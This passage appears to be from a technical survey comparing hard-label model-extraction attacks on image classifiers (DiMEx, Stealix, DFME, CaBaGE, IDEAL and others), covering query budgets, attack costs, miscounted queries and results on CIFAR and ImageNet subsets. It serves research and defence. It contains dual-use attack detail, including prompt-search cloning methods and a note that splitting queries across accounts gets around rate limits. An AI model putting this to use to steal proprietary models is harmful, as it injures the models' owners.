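The victim is a ResNet-34 that started from ImageNet weights, and the clone is a ResNet-18. STL-10 contains photographs of animals and vehicles at 96 × 96 pixels. The figures are agreement with the victim, using hard labels:

| Dataset | Attack | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DiMEx | 41.5% | 68.9% | 83.1% |
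| CIFAR-10 | DFME | 25.1% | 62.3% | 85.2% |
| SVHN | DiMEx | 52.1% | 81.5% | 92.4% |
| SVHN | DFME | 35.6% | 75.2% | 94.1% |
| STL-10 | DiMEx | 45.2% | 71.4% | 80.8% |
| STL-10 | DFME | 12.4% | 35.6% | 79.4% |

On CIFAR-10, DiMEx leads by 16 points at 2,000 queries but trails by two points at 100,000. DFME's scores are hard to reconcile with other papers, since it reached only 23.7% accuracy with 20 million hard labels in *Stealix* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

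If the crossover is real, it is probably because Stable Diffusion stays fixed during the attack. DFME's generator can keep adapting to the clone's remaining errors, while DiMEx trains its clone only after the search ends. An attacker with a large budget might do best to start with diffusion images and switch to a trained generator later, though Thesia and Suthar don't test this. On STL-10, where the generator has nine times as many pixels to learn as on CIFAR-10, DiMEx still leads DFME slightly at 100,000 queries.

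### The entropy of a single label is always zero

Hard labels are a basic problem for DiMEx's search because the entropy of the victim's output is always zero. If the victim returns only "cat", its output is 1 for cat and 0 for everything else, so the entropy is $-1 \cdot \log 1 = 0$, with the terms for the other classes counted as zero. The entropy is the same for a perfect photograph of a cat and a picture exactly halfway between cat and dog.

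The Gaussian process then receives a zero in every round and predicts zero everywhere. Only its uncertainty still varies, so a search guided by uncertainty would pick points far from those already tried. This spreads the images out, which may be useful in itself, but it doesn't target decision boundaries.

Thesia and Suthar assume a victim that returns only the top-1 class and report hard-label results, but the only search objective they give is entropy. Their results are consistent with the search failing when it has only hard labels. At 2,000 queries on CIFAR-10, the agreement of their method, DiMEx, is 16.8 points lower with hard labels than with soft ones. The difference is 8.4 points for DFME and 5.8 for Knockoff Nets, which sends real photographs and needs no search. DiMEx still beats Knockoff Nets with hard labels, by 41.5% to 35.4%, but the diffusion images alone might explain that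 lead.

Thesia and Suthar also propose a defence, and one result from testing it suggests otherwise. Part of the defence flags customers whose successive queries keep moving in the same direction through the victim's internal features. This part alone cut the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 84.9% to 41.2%. A search that receives only zeros should not drift steadily in one direction, so the attack may have used some other signal. But they don't state whether the attacker saw hard or soft labels in this test.

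### Counting labels across the cloud

The cloud offers a possible repair. The attacker already has a hard label for every image in it, and can compute the entropy of the label frequencies instead of the entropy of one answer:

| Labels in a cloud of ten images | Entropy of the frequencies |
|---|---|
| ten cats | 0 |
| nine cats, one dog | 0.33 |
| six cats, four dogs | 0.67 |
| five cats, five dogs | 0.69 |
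| four cats, three dogs, three deer | 1.09 |

This needs no extra queries and removes the need to query the centre. It resembles the boundary search in ZSDB3KD, which also uses how often small random changes flip the label. Thesia and Suthar present the cloud only as training data for the clone.

The repair is unreliable when the clouds are small. If a tenth of the images around a point would be dogs, a cloud of ten contains no dog 35% of the time, and the attacker measures the share of dogs as zero. Larger clouds are more reliable but leave fewer steps for the search, since 2,000 queries are enough for 200 clouds of ten but only 40 clouds of fifty.

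The random changes also have to be the right size. If they are too small, nearly every cloud has a single label, and the search again has nothing to guide it. If they are too large, the labels vary because the pictures in a cloud show different subjects. Label frequencies could therefore guide the search, but only after some tuning, which uses queries.

### Stealix steers by label counts

Zhuang and colleagues use label counts in just this way, though to search over prompts. Their attack, Stealix, works without class names. The attacker needs one real image per class instead, and repeats these steps for each class $c$:

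1. Find a prompt of 16 tokens (words or word fragments) that matches the real image, using a public model that scores how well a text fits a picture.
2. Make ten images from the prompt with Stable Diffusion and get the victim's labels.
3. Compute the *prompt consistency*, the share of the ten that the victim puts in class $c$.
4. Make new prompts that are closer to images the victim put in class $c$ and further from those it put elsewhere. A genetic algorithm recombines the images behind the most consistent prompts.

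In step 4, the loss for a prompt $p$ and an image $x$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(x, p) = \begin{cases} 1 - \cos\left(I(x), T(p)\right) & \text{if } \hat{V}(x) = c, \\ \max\left(0, \cos\left(I(x), T(p)\right)\right) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $I$ and $T$ turn images and texts into vectors that the attacker can compare. In one case, the real image for the class "person" also showed a large dog. The first prompt produced dogs, and its consistency was 0. With one of those dogs as a negative example, the next prompt produced people and its consistency was 1.

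Ten hard labels per prompt were a useful signal. On four datasets, prompts with more consistent labels gave images whose features were closer to those of the victim's real data, with rank correlations between −0.63 and −0.88. This supports counting labels but does not prove that it would work for DiMEx, because Stealix looks for prompts on which the labels agree, whereas DiMEx would need places where they differ.

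With 500 queries per class, Stealix reached 49.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 27.4% for prompts built from class names. The real advantage may be smaller, because Shi and colleagues got 47.9% from class names with the same number of queries and a clone trained from scratch. For both kinds of prompt, the victim put most of the images in the intended class. Zhuang and colleagues attribute Stealix's lead to its many prompts, whose images covered more of the variety in real images.

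They also attacked a public unsafe-image classifier trained on private data. The victim was 92.0% accurate on a test set of 200 images, and the clone reached 73.0% with 1,000 queries. When the query images came from class-name prompts, the clone did no better than random guessing, because Stable Diffusion failed to produce unsafe images from those prompts.

### Data-free attacks and specialised victims

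None of these attacks use the victim's training data, and apart from the single images in Stealix, they send only generated pictures. By the definition of Pei and colleagues, the attacks of Shi and colleagues and of Thesia and Suthar are data-free. But Sanyal and colleagues, whose own use of the term others dispute, called unrelated public images a "weak image prior" and removed animals and vehicles from CIFAR-100. Stable Diffusion's training images include many of both. Shi and colleagues reached 80.6% without querying the victim, so the generator already covers much of the task. For CIFAR-10, these attacks therefore belong with those that use real photographs of the victim's own classes.

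Anyone can download Stable Diffusion, so whether the attack is called "data-free" matters much less to an attacker than whether the web contains many pictures of the things the victim classifies. Thesia and Suthar propose DiMEx for fields without public proxy data, such as medical and industrial imaging, but a diffusion model trained on public images has the same gap. They test no medical victim, and their industrial example is German traffic signs, which are easy to photograph and common online. Zhuang and colleagues tested two medical datasets and report that their attack performs poorly where the diffusion model covers the field poorly.

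Satellite images are an intermediate case. The victim sorts pictures from the EuroSAT dataset into ten kinds of land use with 98.2% accuracy. Prompts with only the class names produced ordinary photographs instead of satellite views, and the clone reached 51.2%. Asking for "an aerial view of a residential area" barely helped, as the victim put only 8.8% of the resulting images in the residential class. The best Stealix prompts raised this to 71.0%, and the Stealix clone reached 65.9% overall. A clone trained on the same number of the victim's own images reached 95.6%, about 30 points higher.

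Pretrained diffusion models are of limited help in model stealing because they make their best queries for everyday objects, and an attacker can train a fairly good classifier for those without querying a victim. A company's most valuable classifier is more likely to recognise tumours or faulty welds, and to steal it the attacker would need a generator trained on such images.

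## How many queries the attacks need and how they are counted

On CIFAR-10 alone, published query budgets for label-only attacks range from 5,000 to 4 billion. The range is wide partly because the clones differ greatly in quality, and partly because some attackers start with photographs or a pretrained image model. All the results below use hard labels.

| Attack | Queries | Victim and its accuracy | Clone's accuracy | What the attacker started with | Source |
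|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZSDB3KD (2021) | 4 billion | AlexNet, 79.30% | 59.46% | random noise | Wang |
| Dual Student (2023) | 20 million | ResNet-34, 95.5% | 78.72% | untrained generator | Beetham and colleagues |
| MetaDFME (2025) | 10 million | ResNet-34, 95.55% | 85.24% | untrained generator | Nguyen and colleagues |
| DFMS-HL (2022) | 8 million | ResNet-34, 95.59% | 92.06% | 20,000 unrelated photographs | Sanyal and colleagues |
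| DFMS-HL (2022) | 8 million | ResNet-34, 95.59% | 84.51% | 50,000 drawn pictures | Sanyal and colleagues |
| CaBaGE (2024) | 8 million | ResNet-34, 95.54% | 89.28% | eight untrained generators | *CaBaGe* |
| DisGUIDE (2023) | 8 million | ResNet-34, 95.54% | 87.93% | untrained generator | Rosenthal and colleagues |
| MetaDFME (2025) | about 2 million | ResNet-34, 95.55% | about 75% | untrained generator | Nguyen and colleagues |
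| CaBaGE (2024) | 250,000 | ResNet-34, 93.85% | 26.03% | eight untrained generators | *CaBaGe* |
| IDEAL, corrected rerun (2024) | 250,000 | ResNet-34, 93.85% | 20.40% | untrained generator | *CaBaGe* |
| DiMEx (2026) | 100,000 | ResNet-34 | 83.1% (agreement) | Stable Diffusion | Thesia and Suthar |
| QEDG (2024) | 30,000 | ResNet-34 | 43.86% | untrained generator | Pei and colleagues |
| Class-name prompts (2025) | 5,000 | ResNet-34, 93.92% | 81.51% | Stable Diffusion and the class names | Shi and colleagues |

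The figure of 4 billion for ZSDB3KD comes from Sanyal and colleagues, and probably covers only one of the ten classes.

Between 2021 and 2022 the query budget fell 500-fold while the clones became much more accurate. Most of the later reductions came with lower accuracy. Among the attacks in the table that begin with an untrained generator, every clone with more than 70% accuracy took about 2 million queries or more. QEDG uses less than 1% of CaBaGE's 8 million queries, but its clone is less than half as accurate.

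The two exceptions rely on Stable Diffusion, and Shi and colleagues' clone was already 80.6% accurate before the first query.

### What a query budget leaves out

A query budget can be larger than the number of queries the attack needs. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, which reviews 47 papers on stealing image classifiers, points out that authors sometimes use the two numbers interchangeably. MetaDFME's clone, for example, reached about 75% accuracy after 2 million queries, and the next 8 million added only about ten points. An attacker satisfied with 75% could stop after a fifth of the budget, but would need real test images to know when to stop.

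Published budgets also leave out the queries spent on tuning. Trying three learning rates at 8 million queries each would take 24 million. *CaBaGe* acknowledges that an attacker without data has no easy way to tune such settings.

The review suggests comparing the number of queries with the size of the victim's training set. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 8 million queries is 160 per image, and QEDG's 30,000 queries is 0.6 per image. Most of the experiments in the review use at most one query per training image, while the data-free attacks with budgets in the millions use at least 100.

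### IDEAL's uncounted queries

The IDEAL paper reports 68.82% accuracy with 250,000 queries, far above CaBaGE's 26.03%, but it counts all the versions of a generated image as one query. IDEAL's code creates these versions while training the clone, by randomly cropping and flipping the image, and sends them to the victim to be labeled.

The appendix to *CaBaGe* works out how many versions there can be. The code pads a CIFAR image by four pixels on each side and cuts out a window of the original size. The window has nine possible positions vertically and nine horizontally, and flipping doubles the total:

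$$9 \times 9 \times 2 = 162, \qquad 250{,}000 \times 162 = 40.5 \text{ million}.$$

At 40.5 million queries, IDEAL would have used about five times as many as DisGUIDE, for a clone 19 points less accurate.

*CaBaGe* describes the budget as 162 times larger, but 162 is the number of versions the victim *could* have seen. The actual number depends on how often the clone trained on each image. If it trained on an image $n$ times, with a new random version each time, the expected number of different versions is

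$$162\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{161}{162}\right)^n\right).$$

| Times the clone trains on each image | Different versions per image | Different images sent in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.7 | 2.4 million |
| 50 | 43 | 10.8 million |
| 100 | 75 | 18.7 million |
| 500 | 155 | 38.7 million |

An attacker who stores the victim's answers never has to query the same version twice, and so sends at most 40.5 million queries. Code that doesn't store them could send more. The true count is unknown without a log of the original runs, but it is probably in the millions.

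The corrected rerun, which reached 20.40%, may understate IDEAL's performance. It removed the crops and flips, so the clone lost the variety they add as well as the extra labels. An attacker could instead keep the altered copies and reuse the original image's label, as QEDG does. The rerun also used a single random seed, whereas the CaBaGE and DisGUIDE results in the same comparison are averages over three runs.

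The SVHN results are some evidence that the lost variety matters. For this dataset the code only flips images, so the true budget was at most double the reported one. Yet the corrected version reached only 67.00% to 72.60% against three SVHN victims, while Zhang and colleagues reported 87.65%. Different victims may account for part of that gap.

The miscount may also affect other comparisons. Pei and colleagues list IDEAL at 33.88% on CIFAR-10 with 50,000 queries, which is higher than the corrected version reached with five times as many. If they ran the published code unchanged, IDEAL received many more labels than their table shows, and QEDG's advantage in queries is larger than it appears.

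### DFME's conflicting results

Even with an accurate count, a result from one paper is a poor guide to what the same attack will do in another. DFME is the clearest case, because so many authors use it as a baseline. All of these results are for CIFAR-10:

| Who reports it | Queries | Victim's answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues, cited by Sanyal and colleagues | 20 million | probabilities | 88.10% accuracy |
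| Nguyen and colleagues | 30 million | probabilities | 59.09% accuracy |
| Beetham and colleagues | 20 million | labels | 68.40% accuracy |
| Zhuang and colleagues | 20 million | labels | 23.7% accuracy |
| Pei and colleagues | 250,000 | labels | 12.35% accuracy |
| Thesia and Suthar | 100,000 | labels | 85.2% agreement |

DFME's 12.35% is the easiest result to explain. Each round uses two batches of queries to update the generator and five to train the clone. With batches of 256, that is 1,792 queries per round, so 250,000 queries allow about 140 rounds, while 20 million allow more than 11,000. DFME also can't use hard labels to estimate the gradient its generator depends on.

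The 29-point gap between the first two rows is harder to explain, since the lower result used more queries. The victims are unlikely to be the reason, because both are ResNet-34 networks with about 95.5% accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues used different input scaling and training settings, which may explain the gap, but no experiment separates the effects of these differences.

Thesia and Suthar's 85.2% is the real puzzle. Their DFME clone had only hard labels and 0.5% of the original budget, yet its score is close to the original result. Three possible explanations fall short:

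- **The metric.** Agreement can be higher than accuracy, but not by enough. The accuracies of Nguyen and colleagues' victim and clone allow agreement of at most 63.54%. For Pei and colleagues' clone, the reported kappa of 0.029 corresponds to agreement of about 12.6%.
- **The victim's pretraining.** Thesia and Suthar's victim started from ImageNet weights. They cite evidence that victims built on large pretrained models, such as vision transformers, are easier to steal than conventional convolutional networks. But a ResNet-34 is a conventional convolutional network, so that evidence doesn't directly apply.
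- **The clone's pretraining.** A clone that had already learned from ImageNet would need far fewer labels. Thesia and Suthar describe the clone only as a lightweight ResNet-18, so this is possible. It would still have to learn the ten classes from images made by a generator that had barely begun to train.

In the rerun by Nguyen and colleagues, where the victim returned probabilities, the DFME clone averaged 22.94% accuracy over the first 7.5 million queries. Thesia and Suthar report 25.1% agreement after only 2,000 hard labels, enough for a single round of the original schedule. Their numbers are hard to believe unless their version of DFME differs substantially from the original, so they are a weak basis for judging DiMEx, whose 83.1% comes from the same experiments.

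The two results with 20 million hard labels also differ by 45 points. The choice of loss explains only part of the gap, because even with cross-entropy, Beetham and colleagues' clone did more than twice as well as Zhuang and colleagues'.

Many papers omit the details needed to settle such conflicts. Of the 47 that *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* reviews, only seven state whether the victim started from pretrained weights, and 18 state whether the clone did. The review recommends comparing attacks only when the attackers have the same knowledge of the victim's data, outputs and architecture. Its largest group of comparable attacks contains at most 11 papers. Comparisons within one paper are safer, though authors may spend more effort tuning their own attack than the others.

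### Money and time

To convert query budgets into money and time, suppose a hypothetical service charges $1 per 1,000 images and accepts ten images a second. For a given budget, the cost is proportional to the price, and the time is inversely proportional to the rate limit.

| Queries | Cost | Time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | $30 | 50 minutes | QEDG, 43.86% accuracy |
| 2 million | $2,000 | 2.3 days | MetaDFME, about 75% |
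| 10 million | $10,000 | 11.6 days | MetaDFME, 85.24% |
| 4 billion | $4 million | 12.7 years | ZSDB3KD, 59.46% |

At this price, IDEAL's reported budget would cost $250, and the 40.5 million queries it may have used would cost $40,500.

Published running times understate how long a real attack would take, because researchers run the victim on their own hardware. Nguyen and colleagues completed MetaDFME's 10 million queries in 4.4 hours, or about 630 images a second. If a remote service processed ten images a second, the same queries would take 11.6 days, and the attacker would spend most of that time waiting for the service.

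Nguyen and colleagues suggest that providers set their rate limits with MetaDFME's 2 million queries in mind. Under a cap of 10,000 images a day, those queries would take 200 days, but an attacker using QEDG would finish in three days. They also argue that attackers can easily get around such limits by splitting their queries among several accounts, which would shorten the attack without reducing what they pay for the queries.

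### The cost of labelling real photographs

An attacker who wants a working classifier could instead pay people to label photographs and train on those. Victims trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 labelled training images reach about 95% accuracy, higher than any clone in the table. At $1 per 1,000 queries, MetaDFME's 10 million queries cost $10,000, the same as labelling 50,000 photographs at 20 cents each. If three people label each photograph, the break-even price falls to just under 7 cents per label. With 2 million queries and one label per photograph, the break-even price is 4 cents, but the clone is only about 75% accurate.

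This comparison assumes that the attacker has suitable photographs to label, which a data-free attacker lacks. An attacker who has them can get the victim to label all 50,000 for $50. Even loosely related photographs can work. In Thesia and Suthar's experiments, Knockoff Nets used ImageNet photographs as queries and reached 79.2% agreement on CIFAR-10 with 100,000 hard labels, which would cost $100.

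An attacker would therefore rarely have a reason to send millions of generated images to steal a model that classifies everyday objects. Doing so makes more sense when suitable images are private or only a specialist can label them, as with medical scans.

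## What happens with a hundred classes or more

Most of the clones described so far learned only ten classes. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size but a hundred classes, and label-only attacks copy its classifiers much less well. The best clone made without photographs or a pretrained image model reaches 64.45% accuracy, compared with 77.52% for its victim. The best such clone with 200 classes reaches 18.02%. There seems to be no published result for the full 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

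### Hard-label results on CIFAR-100

| Attack | Queries | Victim's accuracy | Clone's accuracy | What the attacker started with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFMS-HL | 10 million | 78.52% | 72.83% | CIFAR-10 photographs | Sanyal and colleagues |
| CaBaGE | 10 million | 77.52% | 64.45% | eight untrained generators | *CaBaGe* |
| DisGUIDE | 10 million | 77.52% | 58.72% | untrained generator | Rosenthal and colleagues |
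| MetaDFME | 10 million | 77.28% | 56.42% | untrained generator | Nguyen and colleagues |
| DisGUIDE, rerun | 10 million | 77.28% | 50.21% | untrained generator | Nguyen and colleagues |
| DFMS-HL | 10 million | 78.52% | 43.56% | drawn shapes | Sanyal and colleagues |
| DFMS-HL, rerun | 20 million | 77.99% | 35.78% | drawn shapes | Beetham and colleagues |
| Dual Student | 20 million | 77.99% | 9.77% | untrained generators and clones | Beetham and colleagues |
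| CaBaGE | 2 million | 77.52% | 43.75% | eight untrained generators | *CaBaGe* |
| QEDG | 200,000 | not given | 22.32% | untrained generator | Pei and colleagues |
| Class-name prompts | 150,000 | 79.89% | 60.51% | Stable Diffusion and the class names | Shi and colleagues |
| DiMEx | 100,000 | not given | 59.4% (agreement) | Stable Diffusion | Thesia and Suthar |

The image prior matters far more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Replacing drawn shapes with photographs raises DFMS-HL's accuracy by 29 points on CIFAR-100, compared with 7.5 points on CIFAR-10. The photographs used for CIFAR-100 come from CIFAR-10 and are unusually close to the victim's task, because CIFAR-100 has many near relatives of CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, such as wolves, buses and pickup trucks. Sanyal and colleagues had left these relatives out of the proxy data when the victim was trained on CIFAR-10. With the same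 photographs, *DeGAN* reached 75.62% using the victim's gradients and probabilities, less than three points more than DFMS-HL got from labels. An attacker with photographs this suitable therefore loses little accuracy by seeing only labels.

Attacks without photographs have improved more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. CaBaGE beats the version of DFMS-HL that uses drawn shapes by 21 points on CIFAR-100 and about five on CIFAR-10. It beats DisGUIDE by 5.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.35 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it reaches DisGUIDE's final accuracy after an average of 6.07 million queries, though the interval is wide (±1.81 million).

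MetaDFME's slow-moving generator also helps more with a hundred classes. In the last quarter of the query budget, Nguyen and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 55.54% for MetaDFME and 46.47% for DisGUIDE, a gap of nine points compared with two on CIFAR-10. DisGUIDE's average was still rising quickly, by eight points from the third quarter to the last, so 10 million queries may have been too few for it. As on CIFAR-10, the rerun of DisGUIDE falls well short of DisGUIDE's published result, and so does MetaDFME's best figure. The different input scaling and training settings may again be responsible.

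Dual Student has the lowest accuracy in the table. It trailed DisGUIDE by nine points on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 it trails by 49 with twice the queries. A likely cause is that Dual Student lacks DisGUIDE's class-diversity loss. Beetham and colleagues report that their generator's images were unevenly spread over CIFAR-100's classes, and that some classes stayed hard to generate in repeated runs. Dual Student reached 45.32% with soft labels, which fits this explanation because soft labels make rare classes less of a problem. But DisGUIDE also has a replay memory, and no experiment on CIFAR-100 adds only the class-diversity loss to Dual Student.

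### Small budgets on CIFAR-100

QEDG's accuracy lead over older attacks nearly disappears with a hundred classes. Pei and colleagues report 22.32% accuracy for QEDG with 200,000 queries, 20.08% for DFTA with 400,000, and 20.17% for DFME with 2 million. QEDG still needs the fewest queries, but all three clones misclassify more than three quarters of the test images.

Stable Diffusion makes a larger difference. The clone that Shi and colleagues trained on prompted images had 45.5% accuracy before the first query, more than CaBaGE's clone had after 2 million queries. The victim's labels then added 15 points. On CIFAR-10, 200,000 labels had added only seven, so a clone that starts from synthetic pictures gains more from the labels of a hundred-class victim.

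DiMEx's 59.4% is agreement with the victim, which on CIFAR-100 can be well above accuracy because a clone can share the victim's many mistakes. CaBaGE's clone, for example, agrees with its victim on 70.54% of test images but classifies only 64.45% correctly. If DiMEx's clone has a similar gap, its accuracy is in the low fifties.

The baseline in the DiMEx experiments is hard to believe, as it was on CIFAR-10. Thesia and Suthar report 40.0% agreement for DFME with 100,000 hard labels, but Shi and colleagues got 1.05% accuracy from the same attack with 150,000, and Beetham and colleagues got 6.91% with 20 million.

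With a hundred classes, an attacker can easily make the victim misclassify an image but can rarely make it predict a chosen wrong class. Adversarial images made with BIM on QEDG's clone, with pixel changes of up to 32/255, fooled the CIFAR-100 victim 91.84% of the time. DaST's clone reached 91.59%, so this success rate is a poor measure of either clone's quality. When the attacker chose the wrong class in advance, the rates fell to 12.66% for QEDG and 10.88% for DaST. Both are about ten times the rate expected by chance, but well below the 31.88% that QEDG reached on CIFAR-10.

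### What the missing scores cost

CaBaGE gives the best comparison of hard and soft labels, because *CaBaGe* tests both on the same victims:

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Clone, soft labels | Clone, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.54% | 94.36% (20 million queries) | 89.28% (8 million queries) |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.52% | 75.96% (10 million queries) | 64.45% (10 million queries) |

With soft labels, the clone ends 1.2 points below the victim on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 points below on CIFAR-100, so the extra classes make almost no difference. With hard labels, the gap doubles from 6.3 points on CIFAR-10 to 13.1 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, the clone agrees with the victim 89.56% of the time with soft labels and 70.54% with hard ones.

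When the victim returns its scores, a generator trained without real data can produce images that cover a hundred classes well enough to copy the victim almost completely. The images are therefore unlikely to be the only limit on the hard-label attack. The attacker has to make up for the missing scores with many more images, and 10 million were not enough. The comparison is imperfect because the generator learns from the clones, and clones trained on soft labels give it a better training signal.

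### Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet

Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes and images with four times as many pixels. With 2 million hard labels, CaBaGE's clone reached 15.36% accuracy against a ResNet-34 victim with 59.28%, and 11.98% against a VGG-16 victim with 42.04%. DisGUIDE reached 11.87% and 7.87%, and the corrected version of IDEAL reached less than 5% against both. Random guessing would give 0.5%, so the clones learned a good deal, but none is accurate enough to use as a classifier.

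CaBaGE's filter, which picks the queries, seems to hurt on this dataset. Without it, the clones reached 18.02% and 13.43%. The filter balances the images by the clones' predictions, but these clones are wrong about most real images, so that balance may mean little. The eight generators are the most useful part at this scale. Adding them to the class memory raised accuracy by three to nine points on the two CIFAR-100 and two Tiny ImageNet victims. These are averages over only three runs.

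Shi and colleagues did much better on Tiny ImageNet with prompted images. Their clone reached 45.97% accuracy with 200,000 queries, compared with the victim's 64.55%. They don't report the clone's accuracy before the first query on this dataset, so it isn't clear how much of the 45.97% comes from the victim.

Some results labelled "ImageNet" also involve few classes. The ImageNet subset in *CaBaGe* has 12 classes, going by its label in the appendix, and those of Shi and colleagues have ten each. On the 12-class subset, CaBaGe's clones reached 46.83% accuracy against an AlexNet victim with 72.96% and 37.04% against a VGG-16 victim with 78.53%, using 250,000 queries. Nguyen and colleagues list ImageNet among the datasets they had no time to test.

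### How many queries it takes to see every class

A clone can't learn a class that the victim never names. Suppose the attacker's images are perfectly balanced, so that each query is equally likely to return any of $K$ classes. After $m$ classes have appeared, the next query returns a new one with probability $(K-m)/K$, and the attacker waits $K/(K-m)$ queries for it on average. Adding up the waits gives

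$$K\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{K}\right).$$

If the images were balanced across classes, seeing every class at least once would take on average 29 queries for ten classes, 519 for a hundred and 7,485 for a thousand. With $K$ classes, the last one alone would take $K$ queries on average. The total grows faster than the number of classes, but even 7,485 is a tiny part of a budget of 10 million, so coverage would be no obstacle.

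Real generators produce some classes far more often than others, so the number of queries needed to see every class depends mainly on the rarest one. If one image in 100,000 gets a particular label, the attacker needs 100,000 queries on average to see it once. Ten million queries would yield about a hundred examples, and 200,000 would yield two. The chance that at least one class is this rare presumably rises with the number of classes, but each missing class then has less effect on the clone's maximum accuracy, lowering it by ten points on CIFAR-10 but only one on CIFAR-100. A clone with 10% accuracy on CIFAR-100, like Dual Student's, must therefore be failing on most of the classes.

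DaST's generator has a branch for each class, and Pei and colleagues point out that this makes it much larger when the victim has many classes. CaBaGE's filter sets a quota of images per class by dividing a batch of 250 by the number of classes and rounding down. The quota is 25 for ten classes, two for a hundred and one for 200. Above 250 classes it is zero, and the published algorithm would then fill half the batch with the images on which the clones' predictions differ most and half at random, without balancing the classes.

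### Batches that are too small for a thousand classes

The formula for the class-diversity loss implies that the loss also depends on the batch size, but no experiment has shown this.

The loss averages the clone's class probabilities over a batch of images. With $K$ classes, it is lowest, at $-\log K$, when all the averages are equal. If the clone is certain about every image, each image counts towards a single class. A batch of 256 images can then cover at most 256 classes, so the loss can't fall below $-\log 256 = -5.55$, whereas the minimum for 1,000 classes is $-\log 1000 = -6.91$. The generator can close this gap only by making images that the clone is unsure about.

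The images don't have to be hopelessly ambiguous. The entropy of the average can exceed the average entropy of the individual images by at most $\log N$. To reach the minimum, the images therefore need an average entropy of at least

$$\log K - \log N = \log\frac{1000}{256} = 1.36,$$

which is about what an image has when four classes tie.

With fewer classes, 256 certain images could in principle cover all of them evenly. But the generator makes each image from its own random vector, so it can't arrange for one image to supply the class that another has missed. Even if its output is balanced in the long run, a single batch will be uneven by chance:

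| Number of classes | 10 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to see every class once, on average | 29 | 519 | 1,176 | 7,485 |
| Classes missing from a balanced batch of 256 | 0 | 8 | 55 | 774 |
| Average distance of the loss from its minimum | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 1.53 |

The last row assumes the clone is certain about every image. The loss would thus still penalize a generator with perfectly balanced and clear images, but not one whose images leave the clone undecided. The penalty is negligible for ten classes. For a hundred, DFMS-HL multiplies the loss by 100, which turns 0.22 into 22, so the effect could already matter on CIFAR-100.

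Using two clones reduces the problem. DisGUIDE, MetaDFME and CaBaGE average the predictions of both, so an image for which the clones confidently predict different classes counts half towards each, and 256 images can cover 512 classes, still only about half of a thousand. The disagreement loss discourages images on which both clones are equally undecided, but it is equally low whether each clone splits its prediction between two classes or confidently predicts one, as long as the two clones' classes don't overlap. With 1,000 classes, images that split each clone's prediction between two classes in this way minimise both losses.

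Such images may not be bad queries, because they lie near the clones' decision boundaries. The attacker could also avoid the problem by training the generator with larger batches. None of the attacks that use this loss query the victim during generator updates, so larger batches would only need more memory and computing time. With 5,000 images, a balanced batch would miss about seven of 1,000 classes instead of 774.

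### Is the number of classes really to blame?

The experiments change several things at once. Going from CIFAR-10 to Tiny ImageNet raises the number of classes, enlarges the images, lowers the victim's accuracy and usually comes with a different query budget. The results of CaBaGE against ResNet-34 victims show how misleading a simple comparison can be:

| Dataset | Classes | Queries | Queries per class | Victim's accuracy | Clone's accuracy | Clone's accuracy as a share of the victim's |
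|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 250,000 | 25,000 | 93.85% | 26.03% | 28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 2 million | 20,000 | 77.52% | 43.75% | 56% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 2 million | 10,000 | 59.28% | 15.36% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 8 million | 800,000 | 95.54% | 89.28% | 93% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 10 million | 100,000 | 77.52% | 64.45% | 83% |

With 2 million queries, the clone of the hundred-class victim is more accurate than the clone of the ten-class victim with 250,000, even though it had fewer queries per class. The total budget seems to matter more than the budget per class. This makes sense if most of the early queries go into training the generator, since 2 million queries allow 8,000 rounds of training and 250,000 allow only 1,000. (The CIFAR-10 clone in the first row is a ResNet-34 and the others are ResNet-18s, which may also play a part.)

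The clone's accuracy falls by almost two thirds from CIFAR-100 to Tiny ImageNet, with the query budget unchanged at 2 million. Tiny ImageNet has twice as many classes and larger images, and the victim misclassifies 41% of its test images. Any of these could explain the drop. A less accurate victim directly lowers the clone's accuracy because the clone also learns the victim's errors.

Having many classes is not enough to stop an attack. On GTSRB, a traffic sign dataset with 43 classes, Dual Student's clone reached 93.20% accuracy with 2 million hard labels, four points below the victim. With the same budget, its clone of a ten-class clothing classifier ended 13 points below its victim. Traffic signs are flat, brightly coloured and designed to be told apart, which probably makes up for the larger number of classes.

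A controlled test would change only the number of classes. An experimenter could train victims of the same architecture on 10, 50, 100 and 200 classes from a single dataset, choosing the classes so that all the victims are about equally accurate. Each attack would be tested with the same total query budget for every victim and again with the same budget per class, using both hard and soft labels and several random seeds in each case.

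A version of this experiment with only one victim would take less compute. CIFAR-100's classes come in 20 groups of five, such as large carnivores or household furniture. The experimenter could have a hundred-class victim return either the class or only the group. The network, the images and the decision boundaries between groups would stay the same. Accuracy would be higher on groups than on classes, so agreement with the victim, corrected for chance, would be the better score.

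### Pretrained victims and clones

Nearly all the victims in these experiments learned their classes from scratch. A company today is more likely to start from a *foundation model*, a large network that someone else has trained on a broad collection of images, and fine-tune it on its own data. Thesia and Suthar report that Raj, Varma and Arora (2025) found in *Examining the Threat Landscape* that victims fine-tuned from vision transformers are significantly easier to steal than conventional convolutional networks. This is because fine-tuning leaves many of the public model's features in place, and the attacker can often download the same model or a similar one as a starting point.

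A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and a clone that starts from random values has to learn all of them from the victim's labels. If the clone's features are already good, the attacker can keep them fixed and use the labels to train only the last layer, which has 51,300 weights for a hundred classes.

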